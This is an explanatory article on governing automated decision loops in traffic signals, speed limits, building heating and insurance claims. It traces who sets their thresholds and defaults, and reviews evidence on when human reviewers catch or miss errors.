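# Automated decision loops without human review: how to govern them in traffic control, building heating and insurance claims

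## How an automated decision loop works

An automated decision loop repeatedly measures some part of the world, decides what to do and acts, and each action affects what it measures next. A household thermostat, for example, reads the air temperature, switches the boiler on or off, and then reads a temperature affected by that switching. Larger loops retime traffic signals, set motorway speed limits, heat whole buildings and pay insurance claims, many of them without anyone reviewing any decision before it takes effect. Someone at a road authority, housing company or insurer is still accountable for them. What that person can reasonably do depends on the loop's parts and how quickly it repeats.

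### One turn of a loop

Traffic signals are a good first example because their designers have published the mechanism in detail. *SCOOT* (Hunt, Robertson and colleagues, 1981) describes a British method of coordinating a town's signals from one computer. More than 130 towns and cities were using it by 1995, according to a government Traffic Advisory Leaflet, *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1995).

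The loop starts with measurement. Coils of wire under the road detect vehicles passing over them. Engineers put the coils at the upstream end of a street, far from the stop line, so that a vehicle shows up in the data before it reaches the queue.

The computer next estimates the queue, because no detector measures it directly. For each approach, it keeps a profile of how traffic rises and falls within one signal cycle, and it blends new counts into old ones so that one unusual minute does not distort the profile. It estimates how many vehicles are waiting from the profile, the usual travel time to the stop line and the state of the lights. The model assumes that vehicles arriving on red join the queue, which drains at a preset rate on green. The estimate can be wrong because drivers park or turn into side roads, and some queues drain more slowly than the preset rate. Hunt and colleagues therefore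 added cross-checks. If standing traffic covers the detector while the model still predicts a short queue, the model has probably undercounted.

A few seconds before each scheduled change of the lights, the program then compares making the change early, on time or late, and picks the option that gives the lowest saturation on the junction's most heavily loaded approach. Saturation is the traffic flow on an approach as a share of the maximum flow it can handle.

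In an invented example, two approaches can each discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour on continuous green, and the lights run on a 90-second cycle. Approach A gets 40 seconds of green, enough for 800 vehicles an hour, and 600 arrive, so it is 75% saturated. Approach B gets 30 seconds, enough for 600, and 540 arrive, so it is 90% saturated. Ending A's green four seconds early and giving the time to B would raise A to 83% and lower B to 79%. Ending it four seconds late and taking the time from B would push B to 104%, and its queue would grow every cycle. The program ends A's green early because that reduces the higher of the two saturation levels from 90% to 83%.

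The worst saturation figure is this controller's objective, the quantity it must raise or lower. Minimum green times are hard limits, which the controller may not cross even to improve its objective. The program also runs two slower calculations. Once per cycle, it calculates whether to shift a junction's whole sequence by a few seconds relative to its neighbours. Every two and a half to five minutes, it recalculates the length of the cycle. The minimum length is typically 30 or 40 seconds, partly to give pedestrians time to cross, and the maximum is 90 to 120 seconds.

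Finally, the computer sends the new timing to the roadside equipment, which confirms the instruction or reports a fault. The next measurement reflects the change, because ending a green four seconds early changes which vehicles head towards the next detector. The time between one decision and the next is the loop period, which averages 30 seconds at a junction with three stages and a 90-second cycle.

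Fifty such junctions produce about 6,000 of these decisions an hour. In early operation, about two-thirds of them were "no alteration", and Hunt and colleagues argued that a few poor decisions matter little because new timings result only from many small changes. That holds for errors that vary in direction, but errors that repeat in one direction accumulate just as the useful changes do, and a person who looked at any single four-second step would see nothing wrong.

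Feedback is less direct in insurance claims. Paying for one motorist's cracked windscreen has no physical effect on the next motorist's. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes how automated decisions about people feed back through later data and later behaviour. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so its decisions determine which examples its next model learns from. People whom a system often rejects may also stop applying. Claims can work the same way. An insurer that investigates only the claims its software flags will find fraud only among those claims, and policyholders may notice which claims go through and change their behaviour. This feedback is slow, and there is none if the insurer never refits its model and nobody's behaviour changes.

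### Adapting and learning

People describing these systems often confuse three properties: acting without review, adapting, and learning. A system acts without review when its decisions take effect without anyone examining them first. It adapts when its output changes in response to current data. It learns when its rule for turning data into output changes through use. A traffic signal on a fixed timetable, for example, acts without review but does not adapt or learn.

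SCOOT adjusts its stored timings to the traffic every few seconds, but it does not learn, because the procedure for adjusting them changes only when somebody installs a new version. In 1995 the Traffic Advisory Leaflet noted that the basic algorithms were still those originally developed, although later versions had added features and operators could give chosen streets more weight. TRL Software's *SCOOT® Version History*, which lists the releases up to version 7.0, includes a 2016 maintenance release that fixed a fault in which the program could sometimes make a signal stage shorter than its permitted minimum. Because a fault of that kind is in the procedure itself, it recurs wherever the triggering conditions arise until a new release removes it.

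*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of two heating controllers, each run for a month in the same occupied house in Indiana. Both adapted to conditions by choosing a thermostat setting every hour from current temperatures and weather forecasts, but only one also changed its decision rule. The predictive controller used a thermal model of the house that engineers had fitted beforehand and left fixed. The other used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. Every midnight it revised its model of the house and the weights it used to trade comfort against energy. By the tenth day its decision rule differed from the one it had used on the first, although nobody had released new software.

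The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learning controller, including once soon after deployment, while it was still adjusting. Comfort stayed acceptable under the predictive controller. Results from one house cannot show whether learning caused the discomfort, because the two controllers also penalized discomfort differently.

A controller can also be trained in advance and then stop learning once it is in use. The speed-limit system on Interstate 24 near Nashville works this way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, describe how they trained its policy, or rule for acting, in a traffic simulator and then deployed the finished policy on the road. The system responds to traffic every 30 seconds, but refinements to the algorithm come through software releases, of which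 there had been 16 by December 2024.

Traffic engineers call SCOOT adaptive because it responds to traffic, but *Recital 12* of the European Union's AI Act explains adaptiveness as "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use", which SCOOT lacks. Buyers and inspectors learn more by asking what changes from one decision to the next and what changes only when the supplier ships new software. The answer determines how long a test remains valid. If the rule is fixed, the tested rule is still in operation even when traffic or tenants change. A test of the learning controller in Indiana, however, describes an earlier version from the next midnight on.

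### Levels of human involvement

Human review means a person examines a decision and can change it before it takes effect. Human supervision means a person watches the running system and can step in, but does not approve each decision. Some automated decision loops run without review or supervision.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two roles by their causal effect. A person is a gate if the process can't produce a decision without their approval. A supervisor is a switch, because the process produces decisions anyway and the supervisor can divert them. This distinction separates cases that look alike on a screen. For example, a clerk is a gate if a payment waits for their approval, but a switch if it goes out after a minute unless they object. In the second case, the payment goes out whether the clerk is satisfied with it or absent.

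The more familiar labels place a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces "in the loop" to an engineering diagram by Sheridan and colleagues, in which a person joins a circuit of sensor, controller and actuator. The paper objects that such phrases now convey little about who controls what.

An approval gate provides review only if the person examines the decision, so a clerk who approves everything by habit is not reviewing. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes the strict view that a gate where approval is routine provides no oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks approval of every decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, and predicts that it will turn into rubber-stamping once volume rises.

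Baum and Laux also include two forms of correction that don't require anyone to watch the system live. People can read the logs afterwards and adjust the system, which only helps with future decisions, or they can set bounds in advance. When a system acts faster than a person can react, as with a car's automatic emergency braking, only advance bounds can still shape the action. A person can set the distance at which the braking triggers but can't veto it once it does.

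Organisations may deliberately run a loop with nobody watching. According to the Traffic Advisory Leaflet for highway authorities, full-time monitoring might not be practical on a smaller network, and SCOOT did not need it. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, accept full automation of critical infrastructure for routine operation and when people are "physically too slow to act", provided the design and its safeguards assure safety.

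### The review load

Reviewing every decision in the Nashville system would mean checking about 185,000 a day. That is the average from Zhang and colleagues, who logged 34,032,683 decisions between 8 March and 8 September 2024. The system has 67 controllers, each setting the speed limit at one point on the road every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, so continuous operation would produce 67 × 2,880 = 192,960 decisions a day.

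Suppose a reviewer needs ten seconds to look at the traffic and the proposed limit and agree or disagree. Checking a full day's decisions then takes 536 hours, or 67 eight-hour shifts without breaks. That is one shift per sign, every day.

A rich enough road authority could pay for sixty-seven review shifts a day, but the reviewers still could not keep up. The program starts with the sign furthest along the road and works upstream, using each sign's decision to help set the next limit. Changing one limit would alter the basis for those upstream, so reviewers would have to check the signs in the same order. At ten seconds per sign, checking the 34 westbound signs would take 340 seconds, by which time eleven more rounds would be due.

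The other obstacle is getting information to a reviewer in time. When congestion appeared unexpectedly, the loop responded in under a minute on average, whereas the control centre recorded the event more than nine minutes after it began. That is when staff logged the event, and a dedicated reviewer with cameras might well be quicker. But to be of use within a 30-second period, the reviewer would have to be eighteen times as fast, and would otherwise be looking at the same sensor readings that the program had already used.

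An authority could instead slow the loop until people can keep up. Fixed-time signal plans work roughly this way. Engineers calculate a plan, check it, and leave it in operation for anything from 15 minutes to several hours. Drivers wait longer as a result. In surveys in Glasgow and Coventry, Hunt and colleagues found that SCOOT reduced vehicle delay by about 12% on average compared with up-to-date fixed plans. Slowing the loop would do more harm for speed limits that warn of a queue ahead, because a warning is useless once the driver has reached the queue. People therefore cannot review traffic decisions at any speed that makes the loop useful.

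Heating usually leaves minutes or hours to review a decision, because a building loses warmth slowly. The controllers in the Indiana house each made 24 decisions a day. At ten seconds per decision, an occupant could check a day's decisions from one controller in four minutes, though some checks would fall at night. A landlord with 1,000 such homes would have just as long to review each decision, but checking all 24,000 would take about 67 hours of work a day.

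Insurance claims have no comparable deadline. A delay of a few days does not change the claim, although the claimant may badly need the money. Insurers could have a person examine each claim but often do not, because it costs money.

These differences determine what a regulator, a court or a customer may demand. If a rule required a person to approve each speed limit in Nashville, the operator would have to shut the system down or have people press a button every few seconds. Useful demands on such a loop apply before and after the decision: limits that engineers set in advance, tests, a record, and a way to stop the loop. The impossibility of reviewing each decision doesn't excuse the operator, who can still run a slower loop or none if no advance limit would contain a bad decision. A landlord need not approve every hourly heating setting, but because a building cools slowly, it is fair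 to ask that someone notice a failed heating system before the tenant is in danger.

An insurer can have people check some claims without checking them all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends varying the controls with the stakes, so that a person approves individual decisions that exceed a set value or affect vulnerable people, and the rest are monitored. If an insurer says that nobody can check every claim, its budget sets that limit, and other people may question the budget.

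## Tracing who decides when a loop runs itself

Suppose a pedestrian in a Dutch city presses the button at a crossing and waits 95 seconds for green. Nobody chose that exact wait, but it results from people's earlier decisions to give late buses priority and to limit how long the main road's light can stay green. The people who made those decisions may work for different organisations and may never have met. Anyone who has to govern the loop, or wants to complain about it, must first find them.

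### What to ask about each element

People can set six elements of a loop: what it senses, its objective and the weights inside it, its hard limits, its thresholds, its exceptions and its updates. A threshold is a value at which the loop's response changes, such as the claim amount above which an insurer's software stops paying automatically. An exception is a case that the rules treat differently, such as an ambulance at a red light. Tracing who decides means finding out who set each element, who can change it, who knows about it and who can object to it.

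The questions of who sets a threshold, who can change it, who knows it and who can contest it often have different answers. In a hypothetical insurance company, the head of claims sets the payment threshold at €500, but only the software supplier can change it in the program. Nobody has told the claims handlers the figure. A customer can contest the refusal of a claim, but not the threshold that led to its investigation.

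A useful answer gives a job title and a document, such as a contract, a configuration file or the minutes of a meeting. "The municipality" is too vague, because it could mean a council vote or a technician changing a setting. If nobody can say who set a value, it may well be the product's default. Besides the official procedure, it helps to ask about the most recent change, including who wanted it, who entered it and who heard about it afterwards.

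Sensing belongs on the list even though it looks purely technical. *Substantively smart cities* (Hacker and Neyer, 2023) recounts how San Diego installed smart streetlights to collect data on traffic and the environment. In 2020 law enforcement used them to track people at Black Lives Matter protests. Investigators who asked only who had approved the streetlights would have missed the decision to track people with them, which is what mattered to the protesters.

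### From the front desk to the design office

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how two Dutch public services computerised. Officials who awarded student grants once had wide discretion to decide cases on their own judgement. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. One girl received less than a boy would have because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for the course.

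Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. By the early 1980s they could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer made the decisions. A person assessed an application only if the student objected.

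Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Before 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine if a road sign was missing. The Netherlands then moved these offences from criminal to administrative law, and cameras and a central collection agency took over most of the work. By 2002 the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts. Statutes contain vague terms that somebody has to define before a program can apply them. For instance, the designers of the grant software built in a reading of the travel-expenses scheme that the administrative court did not accept.

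The argument concerns large agencies that handle thousands of similar cases under legal rules. An insurer's claims department comes close to this. Traffic lights fit less well, because no official sat at each junction judging individual drivers. The designers therefore had little discretion to take over, though they had a great deal of their own from the start. Zouridis, Van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, have since applied the idea to organisations that use data science to direct their resources and interventions.

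Finding the designers does not guarantee that they will use their power well. Fest, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, found that data professionals in the Dutch police exercised discretion and were aware of public values, but that this awareness often did not lead to responsible practice.

However, losing the old system is not obviously a bad thing. Bovens and Zouridis point out that an expert system's decision does not depend on whether an official saw the applicant arrive by car. They cite research by Groothuis and Svensson in comparable agencies, where the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors arose where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily.

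Written rules can also be easier to control democratically than case-by-case discretion, because a parliament can examine one decision tree but cannot listen to thousands of conversations between officials and the public. A court that rejects a rule can correct it for everyone it affects, whereas an official's private prejudice leaves no written rule to read or appeal against.

That advantage depends on whether people outside the agency can see the rule. In the two Dutch cases, politicians approved the legal changes and the spending on computers, but never openly debated whether they wanted the transformation. Bovens and Zouridis therefore propose that parliament check how agencies translate law into software, and that agencies put their decision trees online. They also want hardship clauses, which let people raise circumstances that the program does not cover. Publication alone would not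 have helped the driver in the missing-sign case, because the rule was clear but did not take the facts into account.

### The people left watching

Designers rarely remove everyone from an automated system. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the operators who remained in industrial plants and on flight decks. Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as possible and leave operators the tasks that were too hard to automate. The operators usually have to monitor the automatic system and take over when something goes wrong.

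Operators who have to take over from an automated controller need skills that automation gives them no chance to practise. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Someone who has only watched for years may be inexperienced again when the controller fails, and the plant probably needs unusual handling then. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a person summoned by an alarm has no time to do this.

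Monitoring is hard for other reasons. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when little happened on it. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. When a computer decides faster than a person can, as with Nashville's speed limits, the person cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

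These problems are worst where a person must keep the process running. Bainbridge accepts automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and a road junction is closer to that case than an aircraft in flight. Where people have to take over, they need regular hands-on control or simulator practice. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators rarely intervene. At a traffic authority, the skill most at risk is probably reading and rewriting signal programs, which engineers can lose if contractors do all the work.

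Operators may also take the blame when the system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined several high-profile accidents and their media coverage. A moral crumple zone forms when people blame someone who had only limited control over what an automated system did. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on the nearest human operator.

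Some operators are still at fault because they have the means to prevent harm and fail to use them. The test is whether the person could have changed the outcome with the information, skill, authority and time they had. For example, a control-room employee may be able to restart a signal controller but not change the priority it gives to buses. If that priority keeps pedestrians waiting until they cross on red, an investigation that blames the employee overlooks whoever set the priority.

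### South Holland's traffic lights

Dutch road authorities are installing intelligent traffic lights, known as iVRIs. Like ordinary signals, these detect traffic through push buttons and loops in the road, but they also receive data from navigation apps and in-car systems, so they register some vehicles earlier. In one national subsidy round, 28 public authorities committed to building 419 of them by the end of 2024, according to *Voorbeelden van beleidsmatige inzet van iVRI’s* from CROW, a Dutch knowledge organisation for infrastructure and transport.

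The province of South Holland (Provincie Zuid-Holland) states in an algorithm register that the algorithm for its intelligent traffic lights decides in real time with no "human in the loop", but within criteria that people have specified. The table applies the first three tracing questions to that entry as it stood in November 2025.

| Element | Who set it | Who can change it | What outsiders can learn |
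|---|---|---|---|
| What the lights sense | A national project, Talking Traffic, set the methods and models | The LVMB, which manages them nationally | The types of sensor and data |
| Objective and weights | The province, through a priority framework applied to local circumstances | Provincial officials and politicians, who update the framework periodically | The considerations, such as freight or public transport, but not the framework itself |
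| Hard limits | "People", with no post or department | No answer in the entry | One example, maximum green time, without a figure |
| Thresholds | No answer in the entry | No answer in the entry | No values |
| Exceptions | The province, through the same framework | The same officials and politicians | Emergency services can get absolute priority; other road users can get a weaker form |
| Updates | National bodies for the methods; no named post for local settings | The supplier does yearly technical maintenance; the entry names nobody for changes to settings | Reviews every five years, and changes after reports from road users |

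The fourth question has the same answer for every element. Objections go to a legal department at the province. A resident who thinks cyclists should come before lorries can write to that department, but can't quote the framework because it isn't public. The province said that it was "not yet" public, so the province may intend to release it.

The blanks in the row on thresholds matter too. South Holland's lights can give priority to a group of cyclists or a column of lorries. Somebody had to decide whether a group means three cyclists or ten, much as the designers of the grant software had to interpret the travel-expenses scheme. Changing that number slightly could help cyclists more than adding a sentence to the framework.

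One safeguard that is easier to trace is a separate safety algorithm, which stops the controller and sets the signals flashing if it detects conflicting green lights. It is a guard, meaning separate software or hardware that blocks an action that would break a hard limit. It protects people from collisions but does not affect whether the province shares out waiting time fairly.

Register entries need checking. The national Algorithm Register's *(intelligent) Traffic Control Installation* (2025) is a nearly identical entry with a contact address at the municipality of Oss, but it too refers to "the province's priority framework". Oss may follow a provincial framework, or somebody may have copied the text, and a resident could not tell which. Similar entries also carry different risk labels.

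Many other organisations supply or carry the data. CROW (2024) lists car makers, telecom companies, cloud providers, fleet-management providers and signal suppliers, all connected through shared standards and governed jointly. Three redundant clouds merge and distribute the data. A province can adjust its own priorities, but it presumably cannot change a national data standard on its own.

### What Eindhoven's published policy reveals

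Gemeente Eindhoven's *Nota verkeerslichten 2024* (2024) ranks road users at traffic lights differently inside, on and outside the city's ring road. Inside the Ring, emergency services come first, followed by the main high-quality bus lines, pedestrians on important walking routes and cyclists on the main cycle routes. Cars going straight ahead on the main radial roads come last of the seven ranked groups. On the Ring, cars going straight ahead move up to second place. Engineers use the ranking only when a junction cannot meet the targets for everyone.

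The policy also sets a maximum wait of 80 seconds for pedestrians and cyclists at junctions inside the Ring, and 110 seconds in other cases. But its separate table for pedestrians gives 110 seconds with no exception for the inner city. The pedestrian who waited 95 seconds could cite the 80-second limit in a complaint, and the city could reply that the limit is 110. Because the policy is public, an outsider can find that contradiction and ask the city to settle it.

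The city also allows exceptions to its 80-second maximum wait. Emergency vehicles may push other road users past it, and the road manager may accept a junction that misses the standard if the cost of fixing it outweighs the benefit. Engineers compare measured waits with the limit afterwards, and someone then decides whether to tolerate a breach. A person tracing authority needs to find out who makes that decision as well as who set the limit.

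Even the origin of the figures takes some work to trace. The city council adopted the previous policy in 2009. DTV Consultants produced the new one for the city, and its publication details list a later revision of the target values but not who approved it.

Gemeente Eindhoven aims to give people who report a problem a substantive reply within two weeks. It also plans a quick check of each installation about once every five years, or 36 a year. Research the city cites found that a signal program's performance falls by about 3% a year if nobody maintains it, so a right to change the settings is of limited use without staff to exercise it.

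People can also have a say before the lights are installed. CROW reports that applicants for the national subsidy had to give a policy reason for their intelligent signals, and that Wassenaar developed its plan with residents, businesses, emergency services and the cyclists' union. There is some demand for this. Hacker and Neyer describe a survey of 663 residents of Frankfurt (Oder) in which 46% expected a vote on important smart-city decisions and only 7% were content to just receive information. A ranking of road users is general enough for public debate, though few people would want to vote on the timing of one junction.

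### A few seconds in Brussels

Even with a published ranking, somebody still has to set the signal times at each junction. Brandeleer and Ermans (2016), in *When traffic light management prefigures mobility choices*, studied that work in Brussels, where trams and buses signal their approach and the controller lengthens or shortens the green. No vehicle can cut the minimum green, which gives pedestrians time to cross at one metre per second. A high-priority tram or bus can cut the standard green that follows, and two extensions are possible after that.

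The regional transport minister wanted "maximum priority" for public transport, with no signal cycle above 120 seconds and no blocking of successive junctions. Other instructions conflicted, and one official compared the task to fitting two litres into a one-litre bottle. Officials could not, for example, favour both a green wave for cars and free passage for trams.

Bruxelles Mobilité, the regional transport administration, had to work out the compromise. Until 2011 it had two people on the project, who negotiated the timings with STIB, the public transport company, using traffic counts, simulations and complaints. Brandeleer and Ermans conclude that these officials made important strategic choices by adding or removing a few seconds. By 2014 they had equipped only 20 of the 60 junctions they considered strategic, although trams and buses lost most time at such junctions.

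This supports the view that the people who configure a system hold the discretion, but it shows why politicians may be happy to leave it with them. A minister who asks for priority "within the limits of what is acceptable" need not say how long motorists should wait. Officials then learn what is acceptable partly from complaints, and people notice a new queue of cars more readily than a bus journey that is a minute shorter.

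Some interests also had better access than others. The administration, STIB and three subcontractors took part regularly, and municipalities and police joined at times. No organisation for pedestrians or cyclists appears among the participants. The City of Brussels had a stronger position because it controlled its own signals, and it did not accept the region's proposals to take over about thirty junctions.

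### Defaults and contracts

A supplier's default setting can become policy without anyone at the authority choosing it. For example, a city might buy signal software with "bus priority" but not specify how much, leaving the supplier to set the amount. If the supplier's default extended the green light by ten seconds for each bus, thirty buses an hour could take up to five minutes an hour from the side road.

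A buyer can prevent this by specifying the value. When there is no traffic, a signal can rest on green for the main road or on red in every direction, and Gemeente Eindhoven normally requires red. It also sets the flashing green for pedestrians at three seconds and requires designers to round the safety interval between conflicting greens up to the next half second. If a city left these settings out of its specification, whoever wrote the program would choose them.

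The contract affects who can change a setting. Eindhoven prefers signal programs written in a language that does not depend on the manufacturer, which should make it easier for another firm or the city's own staff to alter them. But intelligent lights make the city more dependent on suppliers, because they need regular updates to stay connected to the national data platform. An update can change how a signal behaves without the city requesting it. For example, the SCOOT release that corrected overly short stages could do this. Eindhoven therefore wants update schedules in its maintenance contracts, and will expand its use of the intelligent functions only if their benefits are proven, updates are well organised and costs are known.

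Eindhoven's contract does not cover some decisions. The city is responsible for signal information only until it reaches the national platform. App and in-car service providers decide how to show it to drivers, so a complaint about a misleading countdown on a phone might have to go to them.

Private subcontractors at first helped to produce the timing plans in Brussels, but Bruxelles Mobilité has made its own since 2014. Brandeleer and Ermans report that it also bought a central control station from Siemens for about €3 million, which lets its staff change junction programs directly. The region still depends on a supplier for the equipment, but it can now decide for itself how many seconds a tram gets.

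Neither the Eindhoven policy nor the Brussels study measures how many settings remain at the supplier's values, so it is unknown how much policy is set by default. An authority can find out for its own signals by asking the supplier to list every adjustable setting with its original and current values. An engineer may have considered an unchanged value and had good reason to keep it. If there is no record of that, the authority should decide on the value itself, and its next contract should require the supplier to give notice of any update that would change it.

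## Choosing which actions need a human decision

An organisation that knows who set a loop's limits and thresholds can decide which of the loop's actions a person should review before they take effect. The consequences of these actions often vary widely. Claims software may pay one policyholder €400 for a broken phone and refuse another €40,000 for water damage, so a single review rule for all claims will be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. Whether an action should be reviewed depends on how much harm it could do and whether a reviewer would catch an error.

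### Three views of where a person belongs

Many governments hold that a person should review every consequential decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies, including a Canadian directive that requires a human to make the final decision in any federal case likely to have a high impact. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, gives three reasons for human oversight: a reviewer can correct errors and bias, is answerable to the people affected, and can consider circumstances that the software ignores. The third reason holds even if people are less accurate than software overall. For example, a claimant whose receipts burned in a house fire has a good explanation for not providing them, but the form has no field for it, so a person has to consider it. Supporters of universal review can also respond to examples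 of careless reviewing by asking that reviewers get more time and better training.

Green thinks this asks too much of reviewers. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction. The promise of review also makes a poor algorithm look safe to adopt, and when the algorithm fails, managers and suppliers can blame the employee who approved the result. Green would put the burden on the institution instead. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to show in writing that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, that the algorithm is trustworthy and that people have overseen it successfully in experiments. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. If an agency would not trust the algorithm without a reviewer, Green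 advises improving it or no longer using it.

Infrastructure engineers would instead let the system act freely within limits it cannot change. Sharma and Pursiainen accept more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. They would still require human approval for high-consequence steps such as restoring a service after a failure, because a controller may behave unpredictably in a situation unlike any in its training. Unlike any reviewer, a well-built limit applies equally to the first decision of the day and the ten-thousandth. But engineers need a quantity to limit. They can cap a pedestrian's wait or set a minimum temperature, whereas no such number separates a justified refusal of a claim from an unjustified one.

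### What reviewers catch and miss

People often accept a computer's answer even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Expertise gives limited protection against it. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

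In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured which errors reviewers miss. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as an AI's work but had prepared them by hand, so they knew which were wrong. Workers caught 82% of the figures with mistakes such as a swapped digit, and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. When they had to apply the rules for a valid figure to recognise an error, they caught only 31%, although the rules were on the screen.

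Some of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the other workers, so they let more errors through but also left more correct figures alone. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. The effect of the extra typing should worry an insurer whose handlers can approve a refusal with one click but must write a paragraph to overturn it.

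Reviewers also bring their own preferences. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). First, 528 people in Italy and Germany did timed sums and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. These people then served as the applicants for 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks, who each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of the professionals, 460 chose unaided, 474 had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told those with advice which kind they were getting.

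The professionals followed the discriminatory AI's advice as readily as the fair AI's. Without advice, they had favoured women. With the fair AI they favoured neither sex, and with the discriminatory AI they favoured men. But they didn't follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always taking the advice. They went against the advice partly to pick the kind of applicant they already preferred. In follow-up sessions with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

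A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that human review is good. Green notes that American judges often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which leads to more detention, and that they have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London instead trusted a live facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

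The strength of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether the reviewer is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It may also depend on who the reviewer is. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compares people from the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the task was easy and the AI's advice was wrong, the West Point group had about 60% lower odds of following it, after adjustment for age, sex, attitudes to AI and performance in practice rounds. Evidence on whether time pressure makes review worse is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology.

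Reviewers are still useful. The workers in the emissions experiment missed nearly a fifth of the most visible errors, but without them every error would have gone through. The results do undermine any policy that counts a reviewer's presence as protection without measuring what the reviewer catches.

### Review that exists only on paper

The people in these experiments were free to disagree with the computer, but employees often are not. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories to decide how much support they received. According to the EDPS, advisers could override the category but had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax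 records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and produced debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but they worked under targets that rewarded volume, and many let notices through without proper review.

The law can encourage this. Green found that 20 of the 41 policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and an organisation can escape such a restriction by adding an employee who approves everything. Another seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

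The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. A reviewer needs a means of intervening, the information to judge the decision, the freedom to override it and intentions that fit the role. Someone inspecting a claims department can check these fairly quickly by asking how many minutes a handler has for each file, what happened to the last handler who overturned a refusal, and whether anyone's bonus depends on speed.

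Gaube, Langer and colleagues (*Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A log full of approvals is not evidence that oversight does either.

### When review improves decisions

Human review can also fail when no software misleads the reviewer. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County handles up to 30,000 requests a year for judgment against people who have not answered a debt claim. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 judgments that the court had granted. The audit found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

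The researchers then trained 66 law students to do the same work, with a checklist and up to ten minutes a case. They assigned the students at random to work alone or with recommendations from a language model, each linked to the passage or table in the file that supported it. The students with recommendations were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 26% faster. On one requirement, the size of the debt when the original lender wrote it off, they made 62% fewer errors. They caught most of the wrong recommendations but accepted some.

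*Humanwashing* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks and where the AI was more accurate than the person. The Los Angeles result was better than usual. The software was more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement, but students who used it beat the software on six requirements out of seven. That margin was not statistically significant.

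A likely reason is that the students could check a recommendation faster than they could find the answer themselves. For example, they could look at the cited page to see whether it gave the date of a last payment. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a job applicant will work hard or a defendant will reoffend. An explanation without checkable evidence may even make matters worse. In an experiment with 220 clinicians that the EDPS describes, wrong advice about antidepressants did damage when it came with a simple explanation.

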